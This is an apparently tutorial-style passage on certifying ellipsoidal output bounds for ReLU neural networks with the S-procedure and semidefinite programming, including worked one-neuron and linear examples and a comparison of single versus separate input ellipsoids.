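If such multipliers exist, the claim follows. For any v with q₁(v) ≥ 0, …, qₘ(v) ≥ 0, every term τᵢqᵢ(v) is nonnegative. The whole sum, including q₀(v), is at most zero, so q₀(v) ≤ 0. For example, we can prove that x² ≤ 1 implies x ≤ 1 by taking q₁ = 1 − x², q₀ = 2(x − 1) and τ₁ = 1. The sum is then −(x − 1)², which is never positive.

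The original claim is about the points of a possibly awkward set, while the combined inequality is about all v, which makes it a matrix condition. Write z = (v, 1) and qᵢ(v) = zᵀMᵢz. Then the combined inequality holds for every v exactly when

M₀ + τ₁M₁ + … + τₘMₘ ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means negative semidefinite. A vector whose last entry is not 0 can be rescaled to make that entry 1, and a vector whose last entry is 0 is a limit of such vectors, so the matrix condition asks for nothing extra. In the small example the matrix has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0 and −2.

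The converse can fail: with several known inequalities, a true claim may have no multipliers that prove it.

### The condition for one hidden layer

In the layer notation, x⁰ is the network's input, x¹ = φ(W⁰x⁰ + b⁰) is the output of the hidden neurons, and f = W¹x¹ + b¹ is the network's output. The proof writes three facts as quadratic forms in the single vector z = (x⁰, x¹, 1).

The first is that x⁰ lies in E(μ, Σ). Multiplied by τ ≥ 0, this becomes zᵀM_in z ≥ 0 with

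zᵀM_in z = τ(1 − (x⁰−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x⁰−μ)).

A box would need one multiplier for every coordinate.

The second is the quadratic constraint for the activation functions. Let G be the matrix with block rows (W⁰, 0, b⁰), (0, I, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Then Gz = (W⁰x⁰ + b⁰, x¹, 1), which stacks the neuron inputs, the neuron outputs and a 1. Q applies to this vector, so M_mid = GᵀQG, and zᵀM_mid z ≥ 0 for every Q in the family from the previous section.

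The third is the conclusion we want, namely that f lies in the output ellipsoid E(−U⁻¹V, U⁻²), where U is a symmetric matrix and V a vector. This ellipsoid is the set of points y with ‖Uy + V‖ ≤ 1, because Uy + V = U(y − (−U⁻¹V)). Hence the conclusion is zᵀM_out z ≤ 0 with

zᵀM_out z = ‖Uf + V‖² − 1.

The theorem of Fazlyab and colleagues is that f lies in E(−U⁻¹V, U⁻²) for every input in E(μ, Σ) if there are τ ≥ 0 and an admissible Q such that

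M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0.

The proof is the S-procedure. For any allowed input, put the true x⁰ and x¹ into z. The first two forms are nonnegative and the sum of all three is at most zero, so the third is at most zero. (The 2019 paper writes A and b for U and V. The letters here follow Hashemi and colleagues.)

With the ReLU constraints that hold everywhere, Q consists of T, ν and η, and the sum of the three matrices is

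| | x⁰ | x¹ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | −τΣ⁻¹ | W⁰ᵀT | τΣ⁻¹μ − W⁰ᵀν |
| x¹ | TW⁰ | W¹ᵀU²W¹ − 2T | Tb⁰ + ν + η + W¹ᵀU(Ub¹+V) |
| 1 | transpose of above | transpose of above | τ(1 − μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) − 2νᵀb⁰ + ‖Ub¹+V‖² − 1 |

The diagonal blocks of a negative semidefinite matrix are negative semidefinite, so the middle one gives 2T ⪰ W¹ᵀU²W¹, which makes T positive semidefinite. Requiring this, as the 2019 paper does, therefore excludes no solutions here. The argument fails when box constraints or further layers add other terms to this block.

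### Making the condition linear

We know the weights, the biases, μ and Σ, and must find τ, Q, U and V. M_in and M_mid are linear in τ and Q, but M_out contains the products U², UV and VᵀV. The condition is therefore not a linear matrix inequality, so a semidefinite programming solver cannot handle it directly.

The products come only from a square. Let F be the matrix (0, UW¹, Ub¹ + V), so that Fz = Uf + V, and let e be the vector whose last entry is 1 and whose other entries are 0. Then M_out = FᵀF − eeᵀ. Unlike M_out, F is linear in U and V. Writing H = M_in + M_mid − eeᵀ, the condition is H + FᵀF ⪯ 0, and the Schur complement replaces it by

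the matrix with block rows (H, Fᵀ) and (F, −I) is negative semidefinite.

To see that the two conditions are equivalent, take a vector (z, w) and evaluate the quadratic form of the larger matrix:

zᵀHz + 2wᵀFz − wᵀw.

For a fixed z, the larger form is greatest at w = Fz, where it equals zᵀHz + ‖Fz‖² = zᵀ(H + FᵀF)z. So the larger form is never positive exactly when zᵀ(H + FᵀF)z is never positive. The text of the proof in the 2019 paper requires H to be "non-negative", but the formula beside it correctly has H ⪯ 0.

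The drawback is that the matrix gains one row for each output. The slider network, treated as having one input vector of four numbers, has 12 hidden neurons and two outputs, so its matrix grows from 17 rows to 19.

The trick works because the weights are fixed. If the weights were unknown too, as in training, they would multiply the entries of Q and U, and the Schur complement alone would not remove those products. Ul Abdeen, Yin and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Learning Neural Networks under Input-Output Specifications*. They fix the input and output ellipsoids and look for a network that maps one into the other. They change variables so that the products of weights and inverse multipliers become the unknowns, which makes the condition convex, and then recover the weights from the solution. With ten hidden neurons and two pairs of ellipsoids, the outputs for all 500 random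 test inputs fell in the required sets.

### Choosing the smallest ellipsoid

Many ellipsoids satisfy the condition, so the programme minimises the volume. If U is positive definite, the half-axis lengths of E(−U⁻¹V, U⁻²) are the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of U, so the volume is proportional to 1/det U. Minimising the volume is therefore the same as minimising −log det U, and the problem remains convex because −log det is convex on the positive definite matrices.

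The result is the smallest ellipsoid that the chosen constraints can certify. A smaller ellipsoid may contain all the outputs even though no choice of multipliers proves it.

Hashemi and colleagues also offer −tr U as an objective. It is linear, which suits the standard form of a semidefinite programme, but it maximises the sum of the reciprocals of the half-axes instead of minimising volume. For example, for a disc of radius 0.5, U has eigenvalues 2 and 2, so its trace and determinant are both 4. For an ellipse with half-axes 0.1 and 10, the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1, so the trace is 10.1 and the determinant is 1. −tr U is therefore lower for the ellipse, although the ellipse has four times the area and is 20 units long. The trace objective also doesn't rule out an eigenvalue of 0, which would leave the set unbounded in one direction, whereas −log det U goes to infinity there.

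The trace also depends on the units of the outputs. Recording one output in millimetres instead of metres multiplies every volume by the same factor, so the smallest-volume ellipsoid stays the same, but the ellipsoid that minimizes −tr U can change. With a single output, the two objectives give the same ellipsoid.

When the outputs lie in a flat set, as they do if the last hidden layer has fewer neurons than the network has outputs, the volume objective can approach zero, and the programme has no optimum. One remedy is to bound the output in fewer coordinates.

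Bounding the output by another shape requires only a different M_out. In their safety-verification paper, Fazlyab and colleagues prove cᵀf ≤ d for a given direction c using the form 2cᵀf − 2d. This form is linear in d, so they minimise d without a Schur complement. Khalife and colleagues bound the output by a polytope in this way, solving one programme for each face, with directions that the user picks in advance. An ellipsoid takes one programme, which also determines the directions of the axes.

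The 2019 paper also mentions the reverse problem, in which the safe region is given and we want the highest probability that the output stays in it. The input set is (x⁰−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x⁰−μ) ≤ α, where a larger α means a higher confidence level. For each fixed α, the condition is a linear matrix inequality. Multipliers that work for one α also work for every smaller one, because decreasing α only lowers zᵀM_in z. We can therefore find the largest certified α by bisection and convert it into a probability with the chi-squared distribution or Chebyshev's inequality.

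### One neuron, worked in full

Let y = max(0, x), with all weights equal to 1 and all biases equal to 0. The input ellipsoid E(0, 1) is the interval [−1, 1], so the true output set is [0, 1]. The certified set is the interval of y values satisfying (Uy + V)² ≤ 1, which has centre −V/U and length 2/U.

With the three ReLU conditions and no local bounds, the sum of the quadratic forms is

τ(1 − x²) + 2λ(xy − y²) + 2ν(y − x) + 2ηy + (Uy + V)² − 1,

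and we need multipliers that make it at most zero for all x and y. Take τ = λ = 1, ν = η = 0, U = 1 and V = 0. The sum collapses to

1 − x² + 2xy − 2y² + y² − 1 = −(x − y)²,

so the programme certifies the interval [−1, 1], twice as long as the true one.

No other multipliers do better. If the sum is at most zero at every point (x, y), its average over any two points is at most zero as well, even if the ReLU cannot produce those points. Choose (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Over this pair the averages of x and y are 0, and the averages of x², xy and y² are all 1. A list of averages like this is sometimes called a lifted point, because it treats x², xy and y² as separate quantities. The averages of 1 − x², xy − y², y − x and y are then all 0. Whatever τ, λ, ν and η are, their terms vanish, and what is left is

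U² + V² − 1 ≤ 0.

So U ≤ 1, and the certified interval is never shorter than 2. If U = 1, then V = 0, which gives [−1, 1] again.

The ReLU produces the point (1, 1) but not (−1, −1), which violates y ≥ 0. Adding the constraint y ≥ 0 does not rule out this pair, because y is +1 at one point and −1 at the other, and a weighted sum of constraints cannot be used to distinguish the pair from two points that both satisfy y ≥ 0.

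Now add a local bound. Since x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic shows that y lies between 0 and 1, so y(1 − y) ≥ 0. Its average over the two points is −1, so the pair no longer stands in the way. Take the multiplier 4 for this constraint (δ = 2 in the doubled form of the previous section), set all the others to 0, and let U = 2 and V = −1. The sum is

4y(1 − y) + (2y − 1)² − 1 = 4y − 4y² + 4y² − 4y = 0,

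which satisfies the condition. The certified interval has centre ½ and length 1, so it is exactly [0, 1].

In this case the programme only reproduces the interval arithmetic bound. Combining the constraints starts to help when the local bound is too loose. Suppose we knew only that y lies between 0 and 2. The input and the ReLU equation give [−1, 1] and the local bound gives [0, 2], both of length 2. The programme's best combination of the two has length √3.

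| Local bound on y | Multipliers | U | V | Sum of the forms | Certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | τ = λ = 1 | 1 | 0 | −(x − y)² | [−1, 1] |
| 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 | τ = λ = ⅔, and ⅔ on y(2 − y) | 1.155 | −0.577 | −⅔(x − y)² | [−0.37, 1.37] |
| 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 | 4 on y(1 − y) | 2 | −1 | 0 | [0, 1] |

The interval in the middle row is shorter than either of the two intervals used to compute it, but longer than their intersection, [0, 1].

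### Several hidden layers

For a network with L hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues stack the input and the outputs of all the neurons into one vector, z = (x⁰, x¹, …, xᴸ, 1). Each layer is recovered as xᵏ = Sᵏz, where the selector matrix Sᵏ consists of zeros and one identity block.

They then write all the layers as a single equation. With two hidden layers, let A have the block rows (W⁰, 0, 0) and (0, W¹, 0), let B have the block rows (0, I, 0) and (0, 0, I), and let c join b⁰ and b¹. For the vector s = (x⁰, x¹, x²), the network's hidden layers are

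Bs = φ(As + c).

The vector As contains the terms W⁰x⁰ and W¹x¹, and Bs contains x¹ and x². The equation is convenient for a proof because it has the form "outputs = φ(inputs)", so the same quadratic constraint applies to it. It would be an odd way to compute the network's output, since s appears on both sides. G now has the block rows (A, c), (B, 0) and (0, 1), and M_mid is again GᵀQG.

M_in involves only x⁰ and M_out only xᴸ, with F = (0, …, 0, UWᴸ, Ubᴸ + V). The theorem, its proof and the Schur complement are the same as before. The final matrix has one row for each input, hidden neuron and output, plus one for the constant.

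The stacked form also allows a repeated-activation constraint between a neuron in the first layer and one in the last, because both appear in z. It also keeps x⁰, so one can bound quantities that depend on both the input and the output, such as the next state of a system that the network controls.

Khalife and colleagues organize the same calculation by neuron. For each neuron, they define a matrix that extracts its input, its output and the constant 1 from z. Each constraint on a single neuron is a 3-by-3 matrix with its own multiplier, and M_mid is the sum of the resulting terms over all neurons and constraints. This suits their list of tanh constraints and lets different layers use different activation functions. Only the repeated-activation constraints involve two neurons each.

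### One layer at a time

We can reduce the computation by applying the one-layer theorem repeatedly. We compute an ellipsoid that contains x¹, use it as the input ellipsoid of the next layer, and continue to the output. Each programme then contains the neurons of only one layer.

Fazlyab and colleagues allow this when no intermediate ellipsoid is flat. M_in contains Σ⁻¹, which doesn't exist for a flat ellipsoid, so they require that no layer be wider than the one before it and that all the weight matrices have full rank. WΣWᵀ is then positive definite whenever Σ is. The slider network doesn't meet these requirements because its first layer goes from four inputs to ten neurons. For such networks they recommend the stacked form.

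The condition is needed partly because the ellipsoid is written with Σ⁻¹. Any ellipsoid, flat or not, is the set of points μ + Ku with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 for some matrix K. We can avoid the inverse by using u as the unknown and absorbing K into the next weight matrix. The condition is also too weak in one respect, because it covers only the affine steps. A neuron that is off for every allowed input always outputs 0, which flattens the set in that direction however narrow the layers are. The user would have to remove such neurons first.

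A more serious drawback is that each intermediate ellipsoid loses information. It contains values that x¹ cannot take, and the next programme must treat them as possible. It also does not record which input produced which x¹, so the method can no longer use constraints between neurons in different layers.

Here is an example with exact numbers. Let the input (x₁, x₂) lie in the unit disc. The first layer has two neurons. One computes y₁ = max(0, x₁). The other has a bias large enough to keep it always on, so after we subtract the bias it passes x₂ on unchanged. The possible values of (y₁, x₂) fill the right half of the unit disc. The smallest ellipse around a half disc has its centre at (⅓, 0) and half-axes of ⅔ and 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, and the one-layer programme finds it. The multipliers are 0.75 on the input, 1.5 on y₁² = x₁y₁ and 1.5 on y₁(1 − y₁) ≥ 0, because

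0.75(1 − x₁² − x₂²) + 1.5(x₁y₁ − y₁²) + 1.5y₁(1 − y₁) + 2.25(y₁ − ⅓)² + 0.75x₂² − 1 = −0.75(x₁ − y₁)².

Suppose the rest of the network reads only the second neuron and outputs x₂. The true output lies between −1 and 1, but the ellipse allows −1.155 to 1.155, and nothing in the later layers can repair this. The stacked programme, once the always-on neurons have been replaced by the identity, needs only the multiplier 1 on the input constraint:

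(1 − x₁² − x₂²) + x₂² − 1 = −x₁².

This certifies the exact output range, −1 to 1. The unit disc is also a valid intermediate ellipse and would have led to the same range. The layer-by-layer method rejected it because its area is 30% larger, so choosing the smallest set at one layer does not always give the best set for the next.

With the same constraints on each layer, the stacked programme never gives a larger ellipsoid than the layer-by-layer method. Take two hidden layers. Let p ≥ 0 be the input constraint, let a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0 be the weighted constraints that the method uses for the two layers, and let g ≥ 0 say that x¹ lies in the intermediate ellipsoid. The first programme proves that τ₁p + a₁ − g ≤ 0 everywhere, so g ≥ τ₁p + a₁. The second proves that

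τ₂g + a₂ + ‖Uf + V‖² − 1 ≤ 0

everywhere. Since τ₂ ≥ 0, we can replace g by the smaller quantity τ₁p + a₁, which gives

τ₁τ₂p + τ₂a₁ + a₂ + ‖Uf + V‖² − 1 ≤ 0.

This is a valid solution of the stacked programme with the same U and V, so the optimum of the stacked programme is at least as good.

Layer-by-layer methods remain attractive for large networks, and the fastest ones simplify the intermediate sets further. The ellipsoidal version of *SDP-CROWN* keeps only ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting enlargement "geometric loss". For example, the earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) turns the unit disc into a tilted ellipse whose coordinates reach 0.71 and 1.58. An upright ellipse with these half-axes would cut off parts of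 the tilted one, so the method scales it up by 1.20, to half-axes of 0.85 and 1.90. Its area is then 1.62 times that of the tilted ellipse. In general, if each coordinate is measured in units of the upright ellipse's half-axis, the true set can be narrower than the enclosure by a factor of up to the condition number of the rescaled weight matrix, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. When this number is large, the enclosure can be almost useless in some directions.

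Chiu and colleagues instead keep the tilted set itself, as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weight matrix. For an ellipsoidal input this is exact up to the first activation functions, and in later layers the only errors are those carried over from earlier steps. The tilted set brings a dense semidefinite constraint that would take a lot of computation, so they replace it with a stronger condition, scaled diagonal dominance, which requires that, after a suitable rescaling, each diagonal entry of the matrix be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. They tested the method on five image classifiers trained without any limit on their Lipschitz constants. Verified accuracy, the share of test images for which a method can prove that no allowed perturbation changes a correct answer, was 17% to 57.5% higher than with the best earlier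 methods. Not all of the gain comes from keeping the tilted set, because the new method also optimises the linear bounds on the activation functions more freely.

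## Several input ellipsoids at once

The programme in the previous section has one input ellipsoid and one multiplier τ. In a stacked input x⁰ = (x₁, …, x_q), each vector xᵢ lies in its own ellipsoid E(μᵢ, Σᵢ), which gives q quadratic inequalities. Hashemi and colleagues give each inequality its own multiplier.

### One multiplier per input

As before, z is the vector (x⁰, x¹, …, xᴸ, 1). For each input vector xᵢ, a selector matrix Eᵢ picks out Eᵢz = (xᵢ, 1). In the slider network, z has 17 entries. E₁ picks out entries 1, 2 and 17, and E₂ picks out entries 3, 4 and 17.

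Let Pᵢ be the matrix with block rows (−Σᵢ⁻¹, Σᵢ⁻¹μᵢ) and (μᵢᵀΣᵢ⁻¹, 1 − μᵢᵀΣᵢ⁻¹μᵢ), and let Mᵢ = EᵢᵀPᵢEᵢ. Multiplying out gives

zᵀMᵢz = 1 − (xᵢ−μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(xᵢ−μᵢ),

which is nonnegative exactly when xᵢ lies in its ellipsoid. The theorem of Hashemi and colleagues is that the network's output lies in E(−U⁻¹V, U⁻²) for every allowed choice of x₁, …, x_q if there are τ₁, …, τ_q ≥ 0 and an admissible Q such that

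τ₁M₁ + … + τ_qM_q + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0.

The proof is the same as for one ellipsoid, except that the sum now has q nonnegative input terms instead of one. With two inputs, the part of the matrix that comes from the input constraints is

| | x₁ | x₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −τ₁Σ₁⁻¹ | 0 | τ₁Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | −τ₂Σ₂⁻¹ | τ₂Σ₂⁻¹μ₂ |
| 1 | transpose of above | transpose of above | τ₁(1 − μ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹μ₁) + τ₂(1 − μ₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹μ₂) |

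The Schur complement and the volume objective are unchanged, so the problem is still a semidefinite programme, with unknowns τ₁, …, τ_q, Q, U and V. Hashemi and colleagues take the family of matrices Q from Lemma 4 of the 2019 safety-verification paper. That lemma has the missing λᵢ, so any implementation of their programme needs the corrected block.

The extra multipliers need very little computation. The slider's matrix has 19 rows with either one input ellipsoid or two, and the second ellipsoid raises the number of unknowns only from 108 to 109. In both cases, 102 of the unknowns are multipliers for the twelve neurons (three each, and one for each of the 66 pairs), and five come from U and V. For the water tanks, which have 25 neurons, going from one ellipsoid to four raises the total from 381 to 384.

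Each Σᵢ must be invertible. If an input is known exactly, its ellipsoid is a single point and Σᵢ⁻¹ does not exist. The remedy is to multiply the corresponding columns of W⁰ by that input, add the result to the bias b⁰, and drop that input from the stacked input.

### What the 2019 framework already allowed

Fazlyab and colleagues had set up the safety-verification method for any input set that satisfies a family of quadratic inequalities. Their main example was a box, with one inequality (xᵢ−l)(u−xᵢ) ≥ 0 and one multiplier for each coordinate. An interval with centre m and half-width r is a one-dimensional ellipsoid, because

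(x−l)(u−x) = r² − (x−m)² = r²(1 − (x−m)²/r²).

The box is therefore a case of the 2021 theorem in which every input vector has a single coordinate. Fazlyab and colleagues also added the products of inequalities for different coordinates, such as (xᵢ−lᵢ)(uⱼ−xⱼ) ≥ 0, but these did not tighten the bound in their computations. For ellipsoids, they covered only the case of one ellipsoid and one multiplier.

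The 2021 theorem is therefore a small extension of the 2019 one. Khalife and colleagues now state the general form in a single line, with one matrix and one nonnegative multiplier for each inequality describing the input set. Hashemi and colleagues contributed the explicit matrices for stacked ellipsoids, an application that needs them, and a comparison with the single-ellipsoid method.

### The reasons for separate ellipsoids

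Hashemi and colleagues give three reasons for not enclosing the stacked input in one ellipsoid. One is that successive readings have independent noise but are themselves correlated, because the same physical system produces them, and this complicates joining them into one vector. This difficulty is smaller than it sounds, because the readings are known when the engineer computes the bound and only the noise is uncertain. Independent noise vectors stack into a vector whose covariance matrix has one copy of the sensor's covariance matrix per reading along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

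They also argue that the separate ellipsoids all have the same shape matrix, whereas the shape matrix of a single ellipsoid would change with time. That is true of an ellipsoid fitted to the variation of the readings, but an ellipsoid for the stacked noise, which Hashemi and colleagues construct in their Appendix I, has the same shape matrix at every step. In both treatments the centres move with the readings, so the engineer has to solve the programme again at each time step anyway.

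The remaining reason to keep the ellipsoids separate is that doing so gives a tighter output bound. If this is right, it is reason enough, since the separate multipliers add almost no computation.

### The comparison with a single ellipsoid

Write dᵢ = (xᵢ−μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(xᵢ−μᵢ), so that xᵢ is allowed when dᵢ ≤ 1. The set of allowed stacked inputs is the product of the q ellipsoids. If every dᵢ is at most 1, their sum is at most q, so the product lies inside the single ellipsoid

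d₁ + … + d_q ≤ q.

Hashemi and colleagues use this ellipsoid for the single-ellipsoid treatment. Its shape matrix has the blocks qΣ₁, …, qΣ_q on the diagonal. With one multiplier τ, the input term is τ(q − d₁ − … − d_q), and with separate multipliers it is τ₁(1−d₁) + … + τ_q(1−d_q). Setting every τᵢ equal to τ turns the second form into the first. Every solution of the single-ellipsoid programme therefore also solves the multi-ellipsoid programme, with the same U and V, so the best multi-ellipsoid solution is at least as good.

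We can learn more by running this argument backwards. Take any multipliers that are not all zero, let τ be their sum and let sᵢ = τᵢ/τ. Then

τ₁(1−d₁) + … + τ_q(1−d_q) = τ(1 − s₁d₁ − … − s_qd_q).

The right side is the input term for the single set s₁d₁ + … + s_qd_q ≤ 1. This set contains the product of the ellipsoids because a weighted average of numbers that are at most 1 is at most 1. So the multi-ellipsoid programme is equivalent to a single-ellipsoid programme in which the weights sᵢ of the enclosing ellipsoid are also optimised for the network. Hashemi and colleagues' single ellipsoid has all the weights equal to 1/q.

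The enclosing ellipsoid with the smallest volume has weights proportional to the number of coordinates in each input vector, so the weights are equal when all the vectors have the same number of coordinates. For one input with three coordinates and another with one, the weights are ¾ and ¼, and the volume is 23% smaller than with equal weights.

Even the smallest enclosing ellipsoid contains many inputs that cannot occur. It allows one reading an error √q times its limit if all the others are exact. For the slider, this lengthens the longer half-axis of a reading's ellipse from 0.44 to 0.63, and for the tanks every half-axis can double. For q inputs with two coordinates each, the single ellipsoid has q^q/q! times the volume of the product, a factor of 2 for the slider and 10.7 for the tanks.

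Keeping the ellipsoids separate can also tighten the local bounds, and with them the constraints on the activation functions. For a first-layer neuron, let wᵢ be the part of its weight row that acts on xᵢ. If each xᵢ lies in its own ellipsoid, the neuron's input differs from its central value by at most the sum of the terms √(wᵢᵀΣᵢwᵢ). With the single ellipsoid, the limit is √(q(w₁ᵀΣ₁w₁ + … + w_qᵀΣ_qw_q)), which is never smaller. For instance, let two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let a neuron have weights 3 and 1 and bias 4.2. The separate limits put the neuron's input between 0.2 and 8.2, so the neuron is always on. The single ellipsoid, a disc of radius √2, gives −0.27 to 8.67, which does not rule out that the neuron is off.

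### Two inputs and a linear output

The size of the gain is easiest to see in a network without hidden neurons, such as y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are numbers between −1 and 1. A ReLU network also has this form, apart from an added constant, if each of its neurons is always on or always off for the allowed inputs.

By symmetry the certified interval is centred on 0. If its half-width is h, the condition is

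τ₁(1−x₁²) + τ₂(1−x₂²) + (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)²/h² − 1 ≤ 0

for all x₁ and x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 0 it requires τ₁ + τ₂ ≤ 1. For large inputs only the squares matter, and they require

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² ≤ h²(τ₁x₁² + τ₂x₂²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest h that satisfies this for all inputs is given by

h² = w₁²/τ₁ + w₂²/τ₂.

The best multipliers with sum 1 are proportional to |w₁| and |w₂|, and they give h = |w₁| + |w₂|. This bound is exact because y reaches it when each input is at the appropriate end of its interval. Equal multipliers, τ₁ = τ₂ = ½, give h = √(2(w₁² + w₂²)).

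| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Separate multipliers (τ₁, τ₂) | Half-width, separate | Half-width, single ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (½, ½) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | (¾, ¼) | 4 | 4.47 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 |

For w = (3, 1) the certificate with separate multipliers is

¾(1−x₁²) + ¼(1−x₂²) + (3x₁ + x₂)²/16 − 1 = −(3/16)(x₁ − x₂)².

The single ellipsoid is the disc of radius √2. Over this disc, 3x₁ + x₂ is largest at about (1.34, 0.45), where x₁ exceeds its limit. The separate multipliers correspond to the ellipse ¾x₁² + ¼x₂² ≤ 1, with half-axes of 1.15 and 2. The ellipse has a larger area than the disc (7.26 against 6.28), but it gives a tighter bound because it is narrower along x₁, which has the larger coefficient.

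With q inputs, the half-widths are |w₁| + … + |w_q| for separate multipliers and √(q(w₁² + … + w_q²)) for the single ellipsoid. They are equal when all the weights have the same size. The single ellipsoid is worst when only one weight is nonzero, where its half-width is √q times the other. For a predictor that relied only on the latest of four readings, it would give a bound twice as wide as necessary. If the weights halved with each step into the past (1, ½, ¼, ⅛), it would give 2.30 instead of 1.88, 23% too wide.

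### Linear maps with several outputs

When the inputs are vectors and there are several outputs, y = F₁x₁ + … + F_qx_q with known matrices Fᵢ. The possible outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from each of the ellipsoids FᵢE(μᵢ, Σᵢ). This set is generally not an ellipsoid. The calculation from the two-number example carries over, and for given multipliers with sum 1 the best output ellipsoid has the shape matrix

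F₁Σ₁F₁ᵀ/τ₁ + … + F_qΣ_qF_qᵀ/τ_q.

Control engineers knew this family of ellipsoids long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Halder (2018), in *On the Parameterized Computation of Minimum Volume Outer Ellipsoid*, relates it to a version by Kurzhanski in which one picks a direction ℓ and makes each τᵢ proportional to √(ℓᵀFᵢΣᵢFᵢᵀℓ). The resulting ellipsoid touches the Minkowski sum in the direction ℓ. With a single output, this rule makes τᵢ proportional to |wᵢ|.

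One set of multipliers cannot give a tight bound in every direction. For example, let y = x₁ + (x₂, 0), where x₁ lies in the unit disc and x₂ is a number between −1 and 1. The possible outputs fill a stadium 4 units long and 2 high, a 2-by-2 square with half discs on its left and right sides.

| Multipliers (τ₁, τ₂) | Half-axes of the output ellipse | Area |
|---|---|---|
| (½, ½), the single ellipsoid | 2.00 and 1.41 | 8.89 |
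| (⅔, ⅓), the best by area | 2.12 and 1.22 | 8.16 |
| Stadium itself | 2 and 1 (half-length and half-height) | 7.14 |

The ellipse with separate multipliers has the smaller area, but it is longer than the one with equal multipliers and does not lie inside it. Separate multipliers are guaranteed to do no worse only on the objective, here the area, so they can give a looser bound on an individual output. An engineer who cares only about the first output would do better here with equal multipliers, or with an objective that measures only that output.

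For a linear map the semidefinite programme is unnecessary, because only the multipliers remain to be chosen. With two ellipsoids, Halder reduces the smallest-volume problem to finding the one positive root of a polynomial. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2026), in *Convex Reformulation of Minkowski-Sum Outer Approximation for Matrix Ellipsoids in Data-Driven Control*, treat a more general problem in which the uncertain quantities are matrices. They start from a linear matrix inequality with selector matrices and one multiplier per ellipsoid, like that of Hashemi and colleagues. They prove that the optimal centre is the sum of the transformed centres and that the multipliers determine the rest. This leaves a convex problem with one positive variable per ellipsoid, which they solve much faster than a programme with matrix inequalities. The optimum is the best ellipsoid that the multipliers can certify,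 and the true smallest one may be smaller. *Anytime Ellipsoidal Over-approximation of Forward Reach Sets of Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021) likewise uses the S-procedure ellipsoid in place of the true smallest one, which is harder to compute.

Kaminaga and Sasahara use their method to enclose all the noise in one ellipsoid, then design a controller. In their tests this took much less time than optimising the enclosure and the controller together, but the performance guarantees were weaker. Enclosing a network's inputs in a single ellipsoid also weakens the guarantee, because the enclosure is fixed before the network enters the calculation. The single ellipsoid removes only q−1 unknowns from the network programme, so the gain is small.

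### Random inputs

In all the examples so far, the limits on the inputs are hard. Sensor noise is usually random, and then the ellipsoids are confidence ellipsoids whose sizes the engineer chooses. If each of q independent noise vectors stays in its ellipsoid with probability p, all of them do so with probability p^q. The output ellipsoid therefore has a guaranteed probability of p^q, not p. With the 95% ellipses of Hashemi and colleagues, this is 90.25% for the slider's two readings and 81.5% for the tanks' four. (Their fault detector also depends on the noise in the next reading, which adds one more factor of p.)

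For 95% joint confidence across all the inputs, each ellipsoid must have the level 0.95^(1/q). The alternative is a single confidence ellipsoid for the stacked vector, sized using the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate. Fazlyab and colleagues' 2019 lemma for Gaussian inputs covers this second case directly. For readings with two coordinates each, the factors α that multiply the covariance matrices are as follows.

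| Readings q | Joint probability if each ellipse has 95% | α per reading for 95% jointly | α of the joint ellipsoid for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| 2 | 90.25% | 7.35 | 9.49 |
| 4 | 81.5% | 8.73 | 15.51 |

The two regions exclude different inputs. With four readings, the joint ellipsoid allows a larger error in a single reading, since that reading's dᵢ, measured with the plain covariance matrix, can reach 15.51 instead of 8.73. But it allows less error in all four at once, because the dᵢ must sum to at most 15.51, whereas the separate ellipsoids allow a sum of 34.9.

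Whether the separate regions or the joint region gives the tighter output bound depends on the network. Let y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, and require 95% joint coverage. The separate regions are the intervals from −2.24 to 2.24, each with probability √0.95 ≈ 0.975. The joint region is a disc of radius 2.45.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Half-width, separate intervals | Half-width, joint disc | Half-width of the exact 95% interval for y |
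|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4.47 | 3.46 | 2.77 |
| (1, 0.1) | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1.97 |
| (1, 0) | 2.24 | 2.45 | 1.96 |

The joint disc gives a narrower bound when the smaller weight is more than about a tenth of the larger one. For equal weights, the separate intervals give a bound 29% wider because they include the unlikely case where both inputs are extreme in the same direction. If the output depends almost entirely on one input, the separate intervals give a bound 9% narrower. Both bounds are wider than the exact interval for y because each method fixes an input region without regard to the network.

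For the slider, Appendix I compares regions of different probability, which puts the single-ellipsoid treatment at a disadvantage. The region made of two separate 95% ellipses has a probability of 90.25%. The single ellipsoid d₁ + d₂ ≤ 2 has a probability of 98.25%, because it is the joint region with α = 11.98. A joint ellipsoid with a probability of 90.25% needs only α = 7.84, so its half-axes are 19% shorter.

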